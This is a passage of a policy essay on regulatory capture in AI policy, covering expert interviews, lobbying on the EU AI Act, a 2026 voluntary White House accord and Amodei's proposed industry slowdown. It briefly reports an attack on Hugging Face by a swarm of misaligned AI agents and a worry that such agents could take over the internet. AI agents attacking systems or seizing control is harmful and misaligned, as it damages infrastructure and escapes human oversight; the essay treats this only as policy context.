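Kevin Wei conducted the 17 interviews online in January and February 2024, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were anonymous and included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at American, British and EU think tanks. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy, let them add to it, and asked which mattered most in AI.

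| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Managing information, such as withholding facts about models | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Overloading policymakers with information | 1 |
| Obstructing official procedures | 1 |

At a single hearing, a developer's witness can present the race with China as the main issue, leave out awkward test results and benefit from the respect that members show a famous executive. Interviewees gave the China argument as an example of agenda-setting more than a year before it dominated Altman's 2025 hearing.

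The timing of testimony adds to the risk of capture. A policy expert in Europe told Wei that the period before anyone drafts a law may be the most important, because it determines the draft's content. Ban and colleagues found that House committees also hear from more companies at that stage. Members are probably easiest to influence then.

Most of the experts worried more about weak or absent regulation than about rules strict enough to shut out competitors. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One, an economist, said the idea of regulatory barriers did not apply to "billion-dollar training runs". The hypothetical $50 million license would add only 5 percent to the cost of such a run. The other, a think tank executive, said developers were not seeking protection from competitors because they had not yet turned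 their models into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds, since developers now sell their products to hundreds of millions of people.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence it had. According to figures Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them.

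The counts show which channels experts had noticed, which may not be the ones that worked best. Agenda-setting in a public speech is much easier to detect than a private threat to move jobs elsewhere. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any of the major AI laws were in force. But the study's central distinction between influence and a bad outcome is still useful for judging what came later.

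### The license that Congress never required

Altman's request for licenses in May 2023 seemed to fit Stigler's theory, because the best-known company in a new industry was asking the government to control who could compete with it. But Congress never passed a licensing law, so the request led to no rule that could have harmed the public.

A critic could reply that the absence of licensing is the harmful outcome. OpenAI lobbied against mandatory approval in June 2026, and other parts of the industry had opposed regulation for years. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would fund candidates who shared its views and oppose those it thought would kill America's technological future. One of Wei's interviewees said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

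Industry influence is only part of the explanation, because the Republicans who took control of Congress in 2025 had their own reasons for opposing regulation.

### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

A better-documented case comes from Europe. In June 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. European lawmakers had been considering whether to classify general-purpose AI as high-risk, which would have brought strict duties. In a 2022 paper for officials, OpenAI argued that its model GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk and gave their developers a separate set of duties.

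Wei and colleagues cite Perrigo's report as evidence that companies which support AI regulation in public often support it much less in private. The contrast with Altman's testimony is a little weaker than it looks, because he told senators that licensing was for much more capable future models. OpenAI could consistently want light rules for GPT-3 and strict ones later. But about a week after the Senate hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the law, then said a few days later that it had no plans to leave.

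OpenAI may well have influenced the text, though it was far from the only company trying. Two of Wei's interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Others described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing power threshold at which a model counts as advanced.

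It is much less clear that the public lost. People used GPT-3 mostly for harmless tasks, and treating every use of it as high-risk would have imposed heavy costs and added little safety. The final law still requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks and report serious incidents, which is arguably a better response to catastrophic risk than the rule OpenAI opposed.

The main problem for senators was that they knew only one of OpenAI's positions. The 2022 paper became public a month after Altman testified. If the subcommittee had seen it before the hearing, a member could have asked him why OpenAI wanted licensing in the United States but lighter duties in the European Union.

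### The White House accord

The clearest example of AI companies writing their own rules is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments that six companies and President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. It had nothing to do with testimony. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg of Meta at a state dinner the week before.

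NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) summarizes Gold's account. Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles that the big AI companies could agree on before their next meeting with Trump. He sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped persuade more companies to join.

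The companies promised four layers of protection, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board to oversee the process

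The accord is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose who checks its work. Wei and colleagues warn that auditors may lack independence or have incentives that distort their findings. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and one that attends the same events as the industry may come to share its views.

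Industry influence on the accord is unusually well documented, because an executive circulated the draft. Whether the accord hurts the public depends on what would have happened without it. It is better than no commitments at all, but much weaker than the mandatory testing and independent assessment that OpenAI had asked Congress to require three weeks earlier. The accord would amount to capture if it took the place of such a law.

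There is little sign yet that it has. Johnson had said before the dinner that Congress could not rush, and Democrats who want binding rules won control of both houses in November. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". On December 3, Reuters reported that the White House had given the six companies until December 31 to form their internal teams and hire auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

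The administration was not simply doing what the companies wanted, either. Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, had opened a broad investigation into the safety practices of Anthropic and OpenAI. The report relies on an anonymous official, and it is poor evidence about Meta, whose chief executive started the accord, because Meta was not one of the two companies.

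The evidence of regulatory capture will be much stronger if, in 2027, members of Congress cite the accord as a reason not to legislate or write a law that lets each developer pick its own auditor.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On September 11, 2026, three days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should deliberately slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

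He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for its competitors.

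An agreement among AI developers to slow down could break American antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. The law exists because such deals can benefit companies at their customers' expense. AI companies spend enormous sums to keep up with each other, so each could save money if they all slowed down together. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

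FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded on September 15 without naming Anthropic. He said companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to entry to protect their position (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). "Everyone should be deeply suspicious about this," he said, adding that this was his personal opinion. By October 7, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The administration's view appears in the headline of Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, where a "moat" is anything that protects a company from competitors.

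Ferguson's suspicion fits Stigler's theory well. A rule that keeps out new companies and a pact that limits competition among existing ones would be more dangerous together than either alone. But Ferguson had opposed broad AI regulation before Amodei wrote his essay. In April he told senators that comprehensive early regulation was "a recipe for killing innovation" (Lima-Strong, *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*, 2026). In August he described competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious" (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026).

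OpenAI also undercut the case for a waiver. Chris Lehane said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Antitrust experts said existing law already allowed companies to coordinate on preventing catastrophes. They may be right about sharing information on dangerous models, which is much easier to defend than an agreement to release new models more slowly. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill earlier in the year, so the idea did not originate with the essay.

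Neither Congress nor the administration appears to have granted a waiver by early December. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes how Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's proposal, and Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, but Trump rejected a slowdown. If the leading companies had captured the government, it would be odd for it to refuse the main thing several of them asked for.

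### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. But he argues that Anthropic should not decide how fast the whole industry moves, because it was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. This criticism does not depend on Amodei being insincere.

In the essay, Amodei wrote that coordination would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A few weeks earlier, however, in a post on X copied by The Code, he had argued that Anthropic's preferred slowdown would hurt the leading companies' business interests because it would restrain only the very best models and not those catching up. Both statements can be true if the leaders keep their positions relative to one another while smaller companies gain on them.

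A slowdown would therefore weaken the leaders' hold on the market if it applied only to them, but strengthen it if it applied to everyone. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a challenger and both progress at the same speed. If a rule halves only the leader's speed, the challenger catches up in a year. If the rule halves both speeds, the challenger needs a year instead of six months to reach the leader's current position.

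Exemptions for small companies address much of Stigler's concern in the same way. Amodei wrote in his post that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, completely exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, but the law exempts smaller frontier developers only from its strictest duties. He also said that the federal testing Anthropic had proposed would be stricter for frontier models than for less capable ones.

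Open models are a harder case, because their developers let anyone download and modify them. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* connects Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony about open models with his later proposal that the government should be able to block models that fail safety tests. It compares him to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for any cheap generic drug to pass. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would benefit from restrictions on free alternatives. The company's safety argument is also sound, since nobody can recall an open model after thousands of people have copied it. A rule covering every model above the same level of danger, open or closed, would be easier to defend than one that singled out open models.

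Amodei has repeatedly asked for rules that would bind his own company, Anthropic. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. On November 30, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on the pace of AI self-improvement and frontier development. He said Anthropic had begun following some of these principles voluntarily.

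Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, found even this too little in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it would take many years, not one or two, to make the risk very small. If he is right, Amodei's plan could amount to weak rules that suit the industry, though Ferguson and Karpf worry about it for almost the opposite reason.

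### The critics' own interests

Those who accuse developers of capture often also have something to gain. Aidan Gomez called Amodei's proposal the latest effort by Silicon Valley's leading companies to shape regulation. He co-founded Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company that competes with them. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies". Wei and colleagues question whether some companies' accusations are sincere, and list Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, among the accusers.

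Warnings about AI risk and accusations of regulatory capture can both be self-interested and still be correct. Lawmakers can set aside motives and look at the text of a proposed rule, especially whom it covers and what compliance would cost a newcomer. Amodei made a similar point in an August post, quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), where he wrote that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of".

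History gives some reason to doubt that AI developers support regulation to keep out competitors. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, though they have often used existing rules to their advantage. The paper, which opposes a central AI regulator, warns instead that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could all lobby such a regulator to protect their work from AI. The regulator could then serve private interests even if it resisted every AI developer.

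### Testimony beside lobbying

Comparing what developers tell lawmakers in public with what they seek elsewhere gives a rough check on their sincerity.

| Company | What it told lawmakers | What it sought or did elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The government should license future models (Senate, 2023) | Lighter EU rules for existing models in 2022; no mandatory approval in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Some rules should be mandatory, starting with incident reports (Commons, 2026) | Asked Congress to require common tests and independent assessment as well |
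| Anthropic | Models should have to pass safety tests before release (Senate, 2023) | Ambivalent about California's SB 1047; supported SB 53; drafted a federal bill with a power to block models |
| Google | Its priority is to work on standards (Commons, 2026) | Signed the accord, under which companies set standards together |
| Meta | Britain can build on its existing regulators (Commons, 2026) | Its chief executive circulated the draft of the voluntary accord |

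OpenAI's positions have varied most, so its testimony is the least reliable guide to what it will support when lawmakers write a bill. Anthropic has been more consistent, with the main exception of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Amodei said Anthropic was ambivalent about the bill and objected that its threshold was too low and would have covered smaller companies. That objection is hard to explain as an attempt to burden competitors.

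Google and Meta said much the same in public and in private, and both preferred arrangements that leave companies in control. Their consistency makes their positions easier to understand, but it doesn't make those arrangements good for the public. If the experts Wei interviewed were right to fear weak rules most, lawmakers should examine these two companies' positions at least as carefully as Anthropic's calls for strict rules.

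The London inquiry is the best evidence that testimony does not have to lead to regulatory capture. MPs heard the companies and their critics on the same day, then recommended a regulator with more power than any of the companies had asked for. At the state dinner, by contrast, Johnson heard from Zuckerberg with no critic to answer him and no transcript.

### Safeguards

Governments that cannot check what an industry tells them have to trust it, so Wei and colleagues put expertise first. They want enough money and skilled staff for government bodies such as NIST, universities and civil society groups. They also recommend funding independent of AI companies for researchers, think tanks and auditors. These measures would help with several kinds of capture, but they are expensive and slow. Technical staff may also bring the industry's assumptions, and the former congressional staffer said that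 offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to support the most extreme regulation.

Transparency rules are easier to introduce but probably less effective. Governments could require officials to disclose their meetings with lobbyists, and require companies to disclose what they spend on dinners and events. One interviewee had attended dinners "where gifting limits were stretched to their broadest definition". Most of the experts doubted that disclosure would be enough, since a published list of meetings shows who talked to whom without changing what they said. But with such a list, the public would have learned of a meeting like Zuckerberg's with Johnson without a journalist having to find a source.

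Stricter conflict-of-interest rules could slow the movement of staff between government and industry. Interviewees said ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to judge which jobs create a conflict. Britain has had the same difficulty, as the dispute over Matt Clifford's roles at Anthropic and ARIA showed. But a government that barred such moves would lose some of the expertise it needs most.

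Wei and colleagues also want civil society groups to take part before lawmakers draft a bill. A committee can easily do this by inviting an informed critic to the first hearing, as the Senate did with Marcus in 2023. But wider consultation causes delay, which matters when models change every few months. Many of the experts thought no specific measure would work against cultural capture. Policymakers can at least learn to notice when they are deferring to someone because of fame or wealth.

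In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee recommended safeguards inside the British government. It wanted officials to measure how new AI policies and standards would affect competition, and to build systematic challenge and outside criticism into their work. It also recommended giving officials more technical training and consulting the public on proposed standards. Ministers could adopt most of these measures without a new law.

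Measuring a policy's effect on competition is a good defense against the kind of capture Stigler described, but it would do little to detect weak rules, because a policy that requires almost nothing of anyone doesn't harm competition. Officials would also need a test for safety, such as whether a proposed rule would have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Outside criticism could help with both problems, as long as critics see the same evidence as the companies' lobbyists and officials have to answer the critics in writing.

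Legislatures could also guard against capture by requiring witnesses to disclose more. Besides a list of federal grants and contracts, a committee could ask each company for the position papers it has sent to other governments on the same subject and any draft laws it has circulated. Members would then know before the hearing where a company's public and private positions differ, and could use their five minutes of questioning to ask why.
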